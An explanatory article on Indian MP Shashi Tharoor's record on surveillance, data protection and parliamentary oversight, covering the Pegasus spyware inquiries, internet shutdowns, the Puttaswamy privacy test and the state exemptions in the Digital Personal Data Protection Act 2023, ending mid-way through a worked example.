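# Shashi Tharoor on AI regulation, data protection and digital rights in India

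## Who Tharoor is and what power his offices gave him

Shashi Tharoor is an Indian politician and writer. Since 2009 he has represented Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of the southern state of Kerala, in the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house of Parliament. He belongs to the Indian National Congress, which has been in opposition since Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won power in 2014. Before entering politics he worked for the United Nations, where he rose to under-secretary-general for communications and public information. He later served twice as a junior minister in Congress-led governments. From September 2019 to September 2022 he chaired the Standing Committee on Information Technology (the IT committee), a cross-party group of MPs that examines the ministries responsible for electronics, communications and broadcasting.

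Tharoor's position on technology and the state is scattered across interviews, letters, essays and committee reports. He holds, roughly, that digital technology is good for development and that the state that uses it must answer to Parliament and the courts.

Tharoor is enthusiastic about digital technology, though the quarrels over spyware can obscure this. In its *Eighteenth Report* (2021), which Tharoor signed, the Standing Committee on Information Technology called DigiLocker, the government's online store for official documents, "a great e-Governance initiative" and complained that too few people used it. In *What Kerala needs today* (March 2026), Tharoor proposed digitising Kerala's administration, backing AI start-ups and cutting 75 per cent of the state's "stifling regulations". He was writing about the permits and approvals that hold up business in one state, so the figure doesn't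 show whether he wants rules for AI. The DigiLocker passage is also limited evidence of his own views, since committee reports rest on consensus and show what a chair would sign alongside BJP colleagues.

In an August 2021 interview carried by The Week, Tharoor called accountability to Parliament a cornerstone of democracy and accused the government of tossing it aside. He was discussing Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to a phone's contents. Although he chaired the relevant parliamentary committee at the time, he wanted an inquiry supervised by the Supreme Court, because he thought judges had powers, and some immunity from politics, that a committee of MPs lacked.

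### Three years in the chair

Tharoor's chairmanship began on 13 September 2019 and lasted until 2022, though accounts of his career often end it in 2021. Business Standard reported that he took over from Anurag Thakur of the BJP, who had become a minister, and that he described the job as "constructively pursuing government accountability to Parliament". He had already chaired the external affairs committee in the previous Lok Sabha, as The Quint noted.

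The Speaker, who presides over the Lok Sabha and appoints the committee's chair, reappointed Tharoor twice. In 2020 some BJP members of the committee wanted him removed. NDTV, in *Shashi Tharoor To Continue As Chief Of Parliamentary Panel On IT*, attributed this to his decisions to summon Facebook executives and to take up the suspension of 4G mobile internet in Jammu and Kashmir. He kept the post, and The Tribune (2021) listed him again among the continuing chairs for the year beginning 13 September 2021.

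The official record of Tharoor's departure is a footnote to the membership list in the *Forty-Second Report* (2023) of the renamed Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. A parliamentary bulletin of 4 October 2022 announced a new committee, with effect from 13 September, under Prataprao Jadhav, an MP from a Shiv Sena faction allied to the BJP. Tharoor's last day as chair was therefore 12 September 2022, although the public learned of his successor only three weeks later. A second bulletin, on 12 October, named another MP to his ordinary seat on the committee. In December 2022, The Diplomat still described him as the committee's head in *India's Controversial Data Protection Bill* (2022).

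Whether this was a sacking depends on what counts as a normal term. Tharoor's one-year appointment expired and the Speaker, Om Birla, gave the next one to somebody else, so formally Tharoor was not removed. But Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, the Congress leader in the Lok Sabha, protested to Birla that changing a chair in the middle of a parliament was "extremely unusual", according to The Quint's *Govt Removes Tharoor as IT Panel Chair* (2022). Nishikant Dubey, a BJP member of the committee, had earlier pressed for Tharoor's removal and moved a privilege motion against him, a formal accusation of misconduct towards the house.

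Congress may have lost the IT chair because of its numbers in Parliament. It lost the chair of the home affairs committee in the same reshuffle, and Udayavani reported in *Cong loses chairmanship of parliamentary committee on IT, Home* that parties receive chairs in line with their strength in either house. That might explain why Congress lost chairs, but not why it lost these two. None of this proves a motive. Whatever the reason, a chair who annoys the government can lose the post within twelve months. Dubey himself later became chair of the IT committee, as OrissaPOST reported.

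Tharoor moved to the committee on chemicals and fertilisers in October 2022, after the Congress leadership proposed him, according to Udayavani's *Shashi Tharoor appointed chairperson of parliamentary panel on chemicals and fertilisers* (2022). He has chaired the external affairs committee since September 2024, and Birla reappointed him from 26 September 2026, according to webindia123's *Parliamentary Standing Committees reconstituted* (2026). That November, the committee included relations with Pakistan among the 18 subjects it will examine, according to the Hindustan Times's *Shashi Tharoor-led Parliamentary panel to discuss India-Pakistan relations* (2026). A different committee oversees the IT ministry, so Tharoor now speaks about data and AI as an MP and an author, with no power to call that ministry's officials.

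### What a standing committee can do

He had that power until 2022, within limits set out in the Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure and Conduct of Business in Lok Sabha* (2024). The house did not change these procedures between 2019 and 2024, so the 2024 text also describes the rules Tharoor worked under.

Each departmental standing committee covers a fixed group of ministries and has up to 31 members. The Speaker names 21 from the Lok Sabha, and the chairman of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, names ten. Ministers cannot be members. Membership lasts a year at most. If a committee's term ends before it finishes an inquiry, it passes its evidence to its successor. This happened with Tharoor's longest-running inquiry, into citizens' data security and privacy. The Lok Sabha's *Presentation of 47th and 48th Reports* records that Jadhav presented the result.

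The BJP had more members on Tharoor's committee than any other party, as Rediff reported in *Parliamentary panel will question govt officials on Pegasus* (2021), and together with its allies it had a majority. Committees decide by a majority of those present and voting, and the chair gets a second vote only to break a tie. A governing coalition with a majority on a committee can therefore outvote an opposition chair whenever it chooses to.

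The chair fixes the day and hour of each sitting, may question a witness first, and calls the other members in turn. These powers matter more because agenda items can be broad. Tharoor took up Pegasus under "Citizens' data security and privacy", a heading that had also been on the committee's agenda under his BJP predecessor.

But a sitting needs a quorum of about a third of the members, which is ten or eleven for a full committee. Without a quorum, the chair must suspend or adjourn. A majority that dislikes the agenda can therefore deny the chair a quorum instead of outvoting him. BJP members did this at the Pegasus sitting of July 2021 by refusing to sign the attendance register.

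A committee may send for "persons, papers and records" and may put witnesses on oath. Two qualifications follow in the same rule:

- If anyone questions whether a witness or a document is relevant, the Speaker decides, and his decision is final.
- The government may refuse to produce a document if disclosure would harm "the safety or interest of the State".

"Interest" is a much broader word than "safety", and the rule provides no procedure for testing the government's claim. In an inquiry into spyware, the most important papers are the ones a ministry could most easily withhold on this ground. The exemption covers only documents, so it does not excuse officials from attending a hearing, but the committee rules set no penalty for failing to attend. The chair can complain of a breach of privilege, but that complaint goes to the Speaker and possibly to a Committee of Privileges whose members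 the Speaker also names.

The remit is narrow as well. A standing committee examines its ministries' budget requests and annual reports, and any bills and long-term policy documents that the presiding officers refer to it. It may not consider "matters of day to day administration", and a ministry could argue that a particular interception order is such a matter. The committee also cannot require that a bill be referred to it. In 2019 the government sent its data protection bill to a specially created joint committee, over Tharoor's objection.

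Sittings are private, and members may not publish evidence until the committee has laid it before the house, so most press accounts of Tharoor's hearings rely on unnamed people who were in the room.

This process ends in a report that has, in the words of the rules, "persuasive value". The Internet Freedom Foundation (2019), a digital rights group that wrote to the new committee soon after Tharoor's appointment, was hopeful about this advisory role, saying that committees give citizens and experts a way into lawmaking and that their recommendations guide Parliament. After the ministry replies to each report, the committee publishes a follow-up that sorts its recommendations by the ministry's response, which allows a rough check of this view. Of the 17 recommendations it made on the IT ministry's 2020–21 budget, the committee counted 12 as accepted and repeated the other five. For 2022–23,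 it counted 16 of 18 as accepted.

Those are good scores, but a recommendation can be counted as "accepted" even if it changes very little. In March 2022, with Tharoor in the chair, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology strongly recommended that the ministry give "top priority" to the privacy of DigiLocker's users. The ministry replied that the service already shared documents only with the user's consent, encrypted what it transmitted and underwent regular security audits. The committee, by then under Jadhav, praised these measures, listed the recommendation as accepted and asked for more users. It had less success when its recommendations required money. It had pressed for more staff at the National Informatics Centre, which runs the government's digital infrastructure, and in February 2023 it was "surprised" to find that a proposal for about 1,400 posts, begun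 in 2014, was still waiting for the finance ministry.

### The Puttaswamy test

A court can strike down a law or an order, which no committee can do, and since 2017 Indian courts have had a constitutional standard for intrusions on privacy. On 24 August that year, nine Supreme Court judges held unanimously in the Puttaswamy judgment that privacy is a fundamental right under India's constitution. The case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar, the state's biometric identity scheme. Earlier rulings conflicted, so the court convened a bench large enough to settle the matter. Justice Kaul observed in his opinion (Supreme Court of India, 2017) that nobody denied the value of privacy. The dispute was over whether it was only a common law right, which any ordinary statute can override, or a fundamental right that binds Parliament too.

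The right is not absolute. In its fullest form, the test for a justified intrusion has four parts:

1. **A law.** The state needs legal authority for the intrusion; an internal instruction or a policy will not do.
2. **A legitimate aim.** The intrusion must be necessary, in a democratic society, for a purpose the state may properly pursue.
3. **Proportionality.** The extent of the interference must match the need for it.
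4. **Safeguards against abuse.** There must be procedural guarantees that officials do not misuse the power.

To read a suspect's messages, the police would need a statute that permits it and a purpose such as investigating a serious crime. Copying one suspect's messages for a month might be proportionate where copying a whole district's would not be. The fourth part covers who approves the request, who checks it afterwards, and what happens to the material. A search must satisfy every part, so one with a good purpose but no legal basis still fails.

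How firmly the fourth part binds is open to argument. The judges wrote six separate opinions. Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Analysis of Puttaswamy* that Justice Chandrachud's opinion, the longest, was only a plurality because it spoke for four of the nine judges. His version of the test has only the first three parts. Justice Kaul's opinion includes safeguards, and Justice Nariman's opinion for the Supreme Court of India records that Kapil Sibal, counsel for several state governments, submitted the same four elements. Later judgments have applied both versions, according to a case summary by LegalFly, a legal information site. A government defending a surveillance law with weak oversight would prefer the three-part version. Its critics can reply that a power nobody checks is hard to call proportionate, and if they are right, the difference between the versions matters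 less.

A larger, practical difficulty is that somebody has to bring a case and show that the state intruded, and people under covert surveillance seldom know about it. Parliamentary questioning could in principle supply the missing facts, which is one reason the committee's weak powers matter to the courts too.

### Main interventions by date

The Quint reviewed most of the episodes from his chairmanship when he lost the post.

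- **December 2019:** Tharoor wrote to the Speaker against sending the Personal Data Protection Bill to a joint committee.
- **2020:** He took up the suspension of 4G internet in Jammu and Kashmir.
- **September 2020:** His committee questioned Facebook India's managing director, Ajit Mohan, about hate speech and alleged political bias.
- **November–December 2020:** The committee discussed Pegasus, as he later told the news agency PTI in an interview that Rediff published.
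- **28 July 2021:** He convened a sitting at which members expected to raise Pegasus; it failed for want of a quorum.
- **August 2021:** He called publicly for a court-monitored inquiry into Pegasus.
- **December 2021:** He presented a report on internet shutdowns, the first of six in the Lok Sabha's *Presentation of the 26th, 27th, 28th, 29th, 30th and 31st Reports*.
- **March 2022:** His committee asked the IT ministry to put the privacy of DigiLocker's users first.
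- **Summer 2022:** The committee questioned Twitter executives about data security after a whistleblower's disclosures.
- **March 2026:** He argued for digitised government, AI start-ups and lighter business regulation in Kerala.

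## Whether Parliament can check surveillance and platforms

### The vote of November 2019

In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered a flaw in its software that let Pegasus into users' phones. By November, Indian activists, lawyers and journalists had learned that they were among the targets. Reports at the time put the number of Indians affected at 121. In its American lawsuit against NSO, WhatsApp later counted 100 people in India out of 1,223 worldwide, according to Open's *The Return of Pegasus*.

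According to The Wire, an Indian news site, when Tharoor put the matter to his committee, he wrote to members that they should check the press reports before judging anyone and find out whether the government had complained to NSO. The Speaker approved the agenda, and Tharoor's note included two suggestions from Rajyavardhan Rathore, a BJP member. When the committee met on 20 November, Rathore still objected that the subject was outside its mandate. Mahua Moitra, of the opposition Trinamool Congress, replied that the committee may examine the IT ministry's annual report, which covers cyber security. The BJP members then demanded a vote on scrapping the agenda.

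Of the 24 MPs present, 12 voted to scrap it and 12 to go ahead. Three members from smaller parties that usually sided with the BJP voted with the opposition. Tharoor used the chair's casting vote to defeat the motion. The argument had lasted two and a half hours, and the officials waited outside until 5.30 pm.

The officials then told the committee very little. Ajay Sawhney, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said that WhatsApp had sent no formal notice of the breach and that the ministry had no official list of the people affected. He said those people could pursue their own remedies under the Information Technology Act. On the same day, his minister acknowledged in Parliament that the breach had affected Indian users, as the Supreme Court of India later noted in *Manohar Lal Sharma vs Union Of India* (2021). Both statements can be true only if the ministry knew of the breach but had not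 established whom it had affected. A home ministry official said that the law allows certain agencies to intercept communications and that he had no information about Pegasus. When members asked why nobody had tried to find out from Israel, which licenses every NSO sale, who the company's Indian customers were, the officials had no answer.

The committee planned to continue in December. Tharoor said the Speaker asked him on the morning of the meeting to postpone it because the BJP had ordered its upper-house MPs to attend a debate, though other committees were allowed to meet. Tharoor moved the meeting to 13 December, Scroll.in reported.

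### The meeting that failed

On 18 July 2021, 17 news organisations published an investigation based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, which they described as potential targets of NSO's clients. About 300 were Indian, including those of Congress leader Rahul Gandhi, at least 40 journalists, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, who had just become IT minister. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone. But Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus on some of the phones it tested, including those of the journalists Paranjoy Guha Thakurta and S.N.M. Abdi, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in *With Pegasus probe, India's Supreme Court is pushing the government to answer*. CPJ also recalled that a former home secretary had told it in 2019 that Pegasus was "available and used" in India.

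Tharoor's committee had called officials from the IT ministry, the home ministry and the telecoms department to a sitting on 28 July. They had known about it since 20 July and had confirmed that they would attend. Scroll.in's *Shashi Tharoor seeks action against three officials who skipped IT panel meeting* reports, from Tharoor's letter to the Speaker, that the home ministry withdrew by email at 2.33 pm, the IT ministry at 2.42 and the telecoms department at 2.52. Two of them cited parliamentary business. The IT ministry said the joint committee on the data protection bill, which Tharoor had opposed creating, urgently wanted to see the same officials at 3.45.

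Ten BJP members came to the meeting room but refused to sign the attendance register. That left nine members, one short of a quorum. If all ten had signed and voted together, they could probably have outvoted the nine and removed Pegasus from the agenda. But a vote had gone against them in 2019, and refusing to sign avoided the risk of another loss.

The reason they gave, according to The Week (2021), was that Congress was preventing Parliament itself from discussing Pegasus. The claim had some merit, since the opposition's protests had brought the session to a standstill. Tharoor replied that the opposition was demanding a debate and the government was refusing it.

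In his letter Tharoor called the officials' absence a breach of privilege and contempt of the house. He cited a standing direction that a ministry's secretary or head must represent it when a committee takes evidence, and said he had not excused anyone. Nishikant Dubey, the BJP member who had pressed for his removal before, asked the Speaker, Om Birla, to ignore the letter and dismiss Tharoor, according to The News Minute. Dubey said Tharoor would otherwise keep raising "irrelevant issues". He also filed a privilege notice accusing Tharoor of misusing the chair. Tharoor said the notice had no validity. Birla is not known to have acted on either man's complaint. He reappointed Tharoor that September, and no official is known to have faced any consequences.

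### Who could have used Pegasus?

Tharoor's case for an inquiry did not depend on proving that the Modi government had spied on anyone. It runs like this:

1. Somebody used Pegasus on phones in India.
2. NSO says that it sells Pegasus only to governments, so a government was responsible.
3. India's government says that no unauthorised surveillance took place.
4. So either the Indian state authorised the spying, and must say under what law, or a foreign state did it, and India needs an inquiry to find out which.

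Tharoor had made the point about NSO's customers in his 2019 note to the committee. In an interview with the news site Newslaundry, written up by Sood in *NL Interview*, he added that authorised spying would be illegal without some special justification. If the spying was neither authorised nor unauthorised, he asked, "who did it and how?" Petitioners in the Supreme Court spelled out the possibility that the spying was foreign.

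Two statutes governed official interception at the time. Section 5(2) of the Indian Telegraph Act 1885 allowed interception only during a public emergency or a threat to public safety. The government also had to consider it necessary or expedient to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states or public order, or to prevent incitement to an offence. An authorised officer then issued an order and recorded the reasons in writing. Both the central and state governments held this power. Parliament has since replaced the 1885 act with the Telecommunications Act 2023, which keeps a similar power.

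Section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 covers data in computers and phones, including stored data. It does not require a public emergency, and it adds the investigation of any offence to the permitted purposes. Rules made in 2009 require officials to keep records and review each direction. Under both statutes, the executive approves and reviews interception, and no judge has to approve it.

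It is doubtful that either statute covers Pegasus. The 1885 power applies to messages that pass through a telecoms network, so an order to intercept a journalist's messages does not obviously permit an agency to switch on her phone's microphone. Counsel for one petitioner told the Supreme Court that Pegasus can also plant false documents on a phone, which is hard to describe as interception. The spying could therefore have been unlawful even if an official had signed an order for it. Tharoor's argument uses "authorised" to cover both signed orders and lawful ones, and the government's denial is similarly ambiguous. Vaishnaw told Parliament that the reports had no factual basis and that India's checks made illegal surveillance impossible. The second claim could be consistent with an agency using Pegasus under an order signed by the right official, if "illegal" meant only surveillance without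 such an order.

Tharoor's two options are also not exhaustive. In October 2021, the Supreme Court's judges listed a foreign agency, a private entity and India's state governments among the possibilities. A state police force could have bought the spyware without the central government's knowledge. A central agency could have acted without authority, in which case the government's denial was mistaken. NSO's claim about its customers is only the company's word, and a private party might have obtained the software another way.

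These gaps barely weaken his conclusion. If a rogue agency or a private hacker infected the phones, Parliament would have even more reason to investigate. The need would disappear only if nobody had infected them, and a forensic examination is the only way to establish that.

### The government's case in court

The government's main defence was national security. Tushar Mehta, the solicitor general, told the Supreme Court that terrorist groups could exploit the facts the petitioners wanted on record. He said such software was not forbidden in itself, since the law already controlled its use, and offered a government-appointed committee of independent experts. The security argument has some force, because people under surveillance can change their phones and habits if agencies confirm which tools they own.

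But the court had not asked for those details. It told Mehta several times that he could leave out anything sensitive and still explain what the government had done since the 2019 disclosures. He filed only a "limited affidavit" that denied all the allegations in general terms, which the judges found inadequate. They held that the state must plead and prove its reasons for secrecy, and that it does not get "a free pass" whenever it mentions national security. They refused to let the government choose the investigators because it was among the accused.

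The judges noted that, despite the politics, the two sides agreed on some points. The petitioners accepted that the state may use surveillance for national security, and the government did not claim a right to spy on citizens for other reasons. They disagreed over whether anyone outside the government could check the reason for any surveillance.

### The judge-led inquiry

Tharoor had asked for a court-monitored inquiry from the start, even while he hoped to pursue Pegasus in his own committee. In *Hopeful IT panel will take up Pegasus issue going forward*, a PTI interview published by ThePrint, he doubted that a joint parliamentary committee could do anything his could not. Scroll.in's *Shashi Tharoor blames BJP for scuttling parliamentary panel meet, seeks Speaker's action* quotes him as saying that judges could get "more searching answers". Apar Gupta, a lawyer who then ran the Internet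 Freedom Foundation, similarly told CPJ that party divisions had impeded the parliamentary committee and that a court-appointed one would not have them.

On 27 October 2021 the Supreme Court gave Tharoor roughly what he wanted. It appointed three technical experts under the supervision of R.V. Raveendran, a retired Supreme Court judge. A former intelligence chief and a cyber security specialist were to assist him. The experts could take statements and call for the records of any authority. The court gave them questions very close to Tharoor's own: whether anyone had used Pegasus on Indian citizens, whether any Indian government or agency had bought it, and, if one had used it, under what law.

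The experts examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but could not say that it was Pegasus. They also said that the government had not helped them. Roy reported these findings in *No Pegasus spyware found in 29 mobile phones*, which covered the August 2022 hearing where the judges read out parts of the report and then resealed it. The committee recommended a surveillance law and a way for citizens to complain about illegal spying.

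Roy's headline is stronger than the judges' statement in court that the malware "cannot be said to be Pegasus", which leaves open what it was. The experts examined only 29 phones, from people who suspected an infection and agreed to hand them over, while the leaked list had about 300 Indian numbers. The result weakens the claim that the state spied widely with Pegasus, but it cannot rule out that somebody did. Nobody outside the court can compare the experts' tests with Amnesty's while the report stays sealed.

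The case next made news in April 2025, when Guha Thakurta's lawyer, Kapil Sibal, cited the American judgment against NSO and asked for a redacted report. Justice Surya Kant, now chief justice, refused to publish anything touching on national security, but suggested that individuals could ask whether the experts had found spyware on their own phones and get "a yes or no answer", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*. The hearing came days after terrorists killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir. The judges said that there was nothing wrong with the country having spyware and that the question was whom it was used against, NDTV reported. They told the petitioners to name people who suspected an infection, according to Verdictum, and set the next hearing for 30 July 2025. In August 2026 the Supreme Court Observer's page on the case, last updated in July 2025, still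 showed it as pending, with no date for another hearing.

Tharoor wanted to know who had planted the spyware and under what law. Yes-or-no answers would help the people who handed over their phones, but would not reveal either.

### Facebook, Twitter and the internet shutdowns

The committee found it easier to question private companies. In August 2020, replying to tweets by Rahul Gandhi, Tharoor said that the committee would want to hear from Facebook about reports on its handling of hate speech in India. It called the company to appear on 2 September, and Facebook India's managing director attended. Dubey complained that Tharoor was disregarding Parliament's institutions to serve his political ambitions. JURIST's *A Legal Analysis of Shashi Tharoor's Power to Summon Facebook* (2020) described the legal position as ambiguous. Dubey's complaint was partisan, but Tharoor had made himself more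 open to it by speaking for a cross-party committee in a reply to his own party's leader. In June 2021 the committee also questioned Twitter's Indian representatives, while the company was in dispute with the government over new rules for online platforms.

The committee's report on internet shutdowns is better evidence of what it could do. Section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act, the same provision that allowed interception, also let governments block messages, and rules made under it in 2017 governed shutdowns. The report is therefore the closest the committee came to publishing a judgment on that power while Tharoor was chair. Three successive annual committees worked on it. The 2019–20 committee ran out of time, the next finished a draft but its term ended before it could consider it, and the third adopted the report in November 2021.

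The resulting *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, found that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept a count of shutdowns. A media report had counted 518 between January 2012 and March 2021, the most in the world, but the committee could not verify this figure. Bihar reported six in two years and Kerala none since 2017. Jammu and Kashmir reported 93 orders since January 2020, though 76 of these confirmed directions that other officers had already given. A home ministry witness said that officials used shutdowns in "the rarest of rare cases" but conceded that their estimate of the benefits might be "slightly subjective". Neither body had studied whether shutdowns prevent violence.

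The law allows a shutdown only for a public emergency or public safety, and it defines neither. The committee found that state governments had cut off the internet to stop cheating in exams, and said that they had "grossly misused" the rules. It did not ask for a ban. Its main recommendations were to:

- define public emergency and public safety, and set up a way to judge whether a shutdown is justified;
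- keep a public, central database of every order, with its reasons and duration;
- add retired judges and other non-officials to the committees that review the orders, and consider adding local MPs and state legislators.

The government rejected the database, saying the Supreme Court had already made the authorities publish their orders. It called the review committees "balanced" because one of the three officials on each is a law secretary, usually from the judicial service. The court's ruling did bring some improvement, as the government then capped each order at 15 days. But orders published separately by dozens of governments do not form a national record, and a reviewer with judicial training still works for the government whose order the committee is reviewing.

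By February 2023 Jadhav had replaced Tharoor as chair. In *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2023), his committee classed three of the 14 recommendations as accepted and four as having received interim replies. It rejected the government's replies to the other seven and repeated its demands. The government had accepted most of the recommendations Tharoor's committee made on the IT ministry's budgets, but it was much less willing to limit or document its own powers.

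Members from the ruling coalition supported the shutdown report, and Jadhav's committee said that it "deplored" the refusal to keep a database, so the report is hard to dismiss as Tharoor's personal campaign. His statements on Pegasus have no such backing. He was speaking for himself when he told PTI that the government was in a "headlong rush to autocracy", and under him the committee published no finding that the state had spied on anyone.

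### Conduct or powers?

Tharoor blamed the government for the failure over Pegasus, and a comparison of the committee's meetings in November 2019 and July 2021 supports him. The rules were the same at both. In 2019 the BJP members signed in and lost a vote, and the officials waited for hours to give evidence. In 2021 the BJP members refused to sign in and the officials stayed away. The shutdown inquiry, which heard witnesses from the same home ministry and telecoms department, also shows that the committee could reach awkward conclusions when its members let it work.

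But the rules made this conduct easy. Ten members could stop a sitting without defending their position in a vote, and the only remedy for an official's absence was a complaint to a Speaker elected by the governing majority. If the committee could have punished absence, the officials would probably have come in 2021, but they could still have said that they had no information or withheld papers in the interest of the state. Even the 2019 meeting, which went as well as Tharoor could have hoped, did not establish who had bought Pegasus.

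Tharoor compared Pegasus with Watergate, saying that the US Congress had brought about Richard Nixon's resignation while India's Parliament could not even hold a discussion. The comparison suggests that this Indian government is not solely to blame. Nixon's opponents controlled both houses of Congress, so his party could not have stopped the hearings by staying away. In India, the governing party usually has the most members on any committee that investigates the government.

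The Supreme Court's experience complicates the case for stronger powers. Its experts could demand records from any authority, but the government did not help them, and the judges made this public and then adjourned. The judges had earlier declined to order the country's top civil servant to answer on affidavit, saying it would only cause delay. A committee of MPs with the same powers would also have had to decide whether to use them, and the government's own MPs would have voted on that decision.

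## How far the state should be exempt from data protection law

Tharoor's recorded comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) are brief and mostly about procedure. His views on the state's use of personal data are much clearer in a bill he drafted. He submitted it in July 2017, seven weeks before the Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental right, and introduced it in August 2018. It was a private member's bill, one from an MP who is not a minister, and such bills almost never become law. He tried again in the next parliament, according to the Lok Sabha's *Introduction of the Data Privacy and Protection Bill, 2019*.

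### Tharoor's own bill

In a 2018 column, *Create an independent Privacy Commission to probe data breaches, says Shashi Tharoor*, Tharoor argued that organisations should normally need a person's consent to use their data. He allowed exceptions for serious crime and threats to the state, but wanted them "strictly and narrowly defined" so that no government could crush dissent in the name of national security.

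Tharoor's bill, the *Data Privacy And Protection Act, 2017*, would ban mass surveillance outright. An intelligence agency that wanted someone's data would have to apply to a Chief Privacy Commissioner, who would have to be a former Supreme Court judge. The commissioner would have 14 days to decide whether the collection was necessary to prevent a threat to security or public order, or deal with a serious offence, and would record the reasons. In a grave emergency the central government could order the collection itself, but the agency would have to tell the commissioner within seven days whose data it had taken. Interception and surveillance orders would last at most 60 days unless the commissioner renewed them. Officials would later have to tell the person affected, unless the commissioner agreed to a delay.

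A panel of five would choose the commissioners. Its members would be the chief justice, the law minister, the leader of the opposition, and one person each from business and civil society.

The bill has problems of its own. Agencies would have to report the name and address of everyone whose data they processed or stored, which could overwhelm a seven-person commission and would create a very sensitive list. Ordinary police could collect data for a serious criminal case without the commissioner's approval, because the bill doesn't count that as surveillance. One clause bars anyone from collecting "sensitive" data, including bank records, without consent, while another lets the commissioner approve the collection of any personal data. Both override the rest of the bill, so it is unclear which would apply to a terrorism suspect's bank account.

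### From the first draft to the Act

Successive drafts of the data protection law gave the government more and more freedom. An expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, produced the first in July 2018. Tharoor criticised it in the Indian Express because its "right to be forgotten" stopped further disclosure of data but did not require anyone to erase it. Srikrishna's draft required government processing to be "necessary and proportionate". Mozilla (2019), the maker of the Firefox browser, pointed out that the 2019 bill dropped those words and let the government exempt any department from any part of the law.

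Tharoor's main dispute over the 2019 bill was about which committee would examine it. Alawadhi (2019), in *Data Protection Bill referred to joint select panel following voice vote*, reported that the IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, said he wanted a joint committee so that both houses could look at the bill. This was a weak reason, since Tharoor's committee also had members from both houses. The National Herald's *Tharoor led panel barred from holding meeting, bypassed on data protection bill* reported that Tharoor wrote to the Speaker that the move set "a dangerous precedent", because the government could now bypass a standing committee whenever a bill was contentious. In the same letter, which the Lokmat Times also quoted, he presumed that the government wanted a chair from the ruling party.

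The joint committee took two years to report. Its version of the bill kept the exemption and added that it applied "notwithstanding" any other law, according to The Wire's *What the JPC Report on the Data Protection Bill Gets Right*. Tharoor's committee might not have done better, since the BJP and its allies had a majority on both committees. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and published a new draft that November.

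After losing the committee chair, Tharoor told Outlook Business in *India Needs A Neutral Authority To Hold Govt Accountable* that having officials rule on appeals against other officials "simply will not do". He had raised the same concern in January 2020 in Newslaundry's *Digital Policy series*, asking whether the government should be the regulator at all. He was less convincing about his own party's record. He told Outlook Business that nobody had demanded a privacy law before Congress left office in 2014, and challenged the interviewer to name a country that had a credible one. But the European Union had adopted a data protection directive in 1995, and the A.P. Shah committee, whose recommendations Tharoor cites as a basis for his own bill, reported in 2012 under a Congress-led government.

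The final bill reached the Lok Sabha on 3 August 2023 and became law eight days later. NDTV's *On Data Bill, Minister's Clarification Amid Opposition's Big Pushback* lists Tharoor among MPs who objected to the bill and raised concerns about the right to information. But in Newslaundry's speech-by-speech account, *No compensation for victims, surveillance state* (2023), he objects on procedural grounds, saying that the "three different versions do not match" and that a committee should study the new one. It was Asaduddin Owaisi, from another opposition party, who warned of a "surveillance state", and Tharoor's Congress colleague Manish Tewari who said that the "entire government universe" would be exempt.

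### How the Act works

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) lets an organisation process personal data with consent or for one of nine "legitimate uses", most of which need no consent. Consent must be free, specific and informed, cover only the data necessary for the stated purpose, and be as easy to withdraw as to give. Several of the legitimate uses are narrow, such as medical emergencies, disasters and court orders, but one lets the state process data to perform "any function under any law". Access Now (2023), a digital rights group, argued that the list is too broad to pass the Supreme Court's necessity and proportionality test.

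Organisations must protect the data they hold, report breaches to the people affected, and erase data they no longer need. Fines can reach Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for poor security, Rs 200 crore for failing to report a breach and Rs 50 crore for most other violations. The money goes into the central government's main account, not to the victim, so a fined central ministry would be paying the government. Tharoor's bill would have allowed his commission to order compensation, even from an intelligence agency.

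The Data Protection Board investigates violations and sets fines. The Act calls it independent, but the central government appoints its members for renewable two-year terms, can remove them after a hearing, and must approve its staff appointments. A member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing the government. The Board can act on a complaint, a breach report, a government reference or a court's direction, but the Act does not empower it to open an inquiry on its own initiative.

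### The exemptions, clause by clause

Section 17 contains these exemptions for public bodies, some of which private organisations can also use:

| Clause | Who is exempt | On what ground | Who decides | Which duties go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17(1)(b) | Courts, tribunals and regulators | Processing necessary for their legal functions | Automatic | Nearly all duties and individual rights; data security stays |
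| 17(1)(c) | Anyone, including police | "In the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting any offence or breach of law | Automatic | As above |
| 17(2)(a) | Any state body the central government names | Sovereignty and integrity, state security, foreign relations, public order, or preventing incitement to related offences | Central government | The whole Act |
| 17(2)(b) | Anyone doing research, archiving or statistics | Processing necessary for that work and not used for decisions about individuals | Automatic, under government standards | The whole Act |
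| 17(4) | Every state body | None needed | Automatic | Erasure; also correction, if no decision affects the person |
| 17(5) | Any organisation or class of them | None stated | Central government, in the Act's first five years | Any provision it chooses |

Clause 17(4) takes away much of what Tharoor asked for in 2018. The Act gives people a right to have their data erased, but they can use it only against private organisations.

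Clause 17(2)(a) has caused the most controversy. The government must name an exempt body in the official gazette, but it need not set an end date or show that the body needs to be free of every duty. Nor does it have to record or give reasons, although an official must record reasons for ordering the interception of a single phone. The Act requires the government to put its rules and two kinds of notification before Parliament, but not exemptions under section 17. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), an analysis by an Indian law firm, calls the result a "regulatory vacuum" and finds that the government's 2025 Rules do not narrow the clause.

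### A pension record in a police database

Suppose the Act is fully in force, and a widow gives a state pension office her address, caste and bank details.

1. **Collection.** The office can ask for her consent or rely on a legitimate use. If it relies on its legal functions, she has no right under the Act to see or correct her record, because those rights depend on consent.
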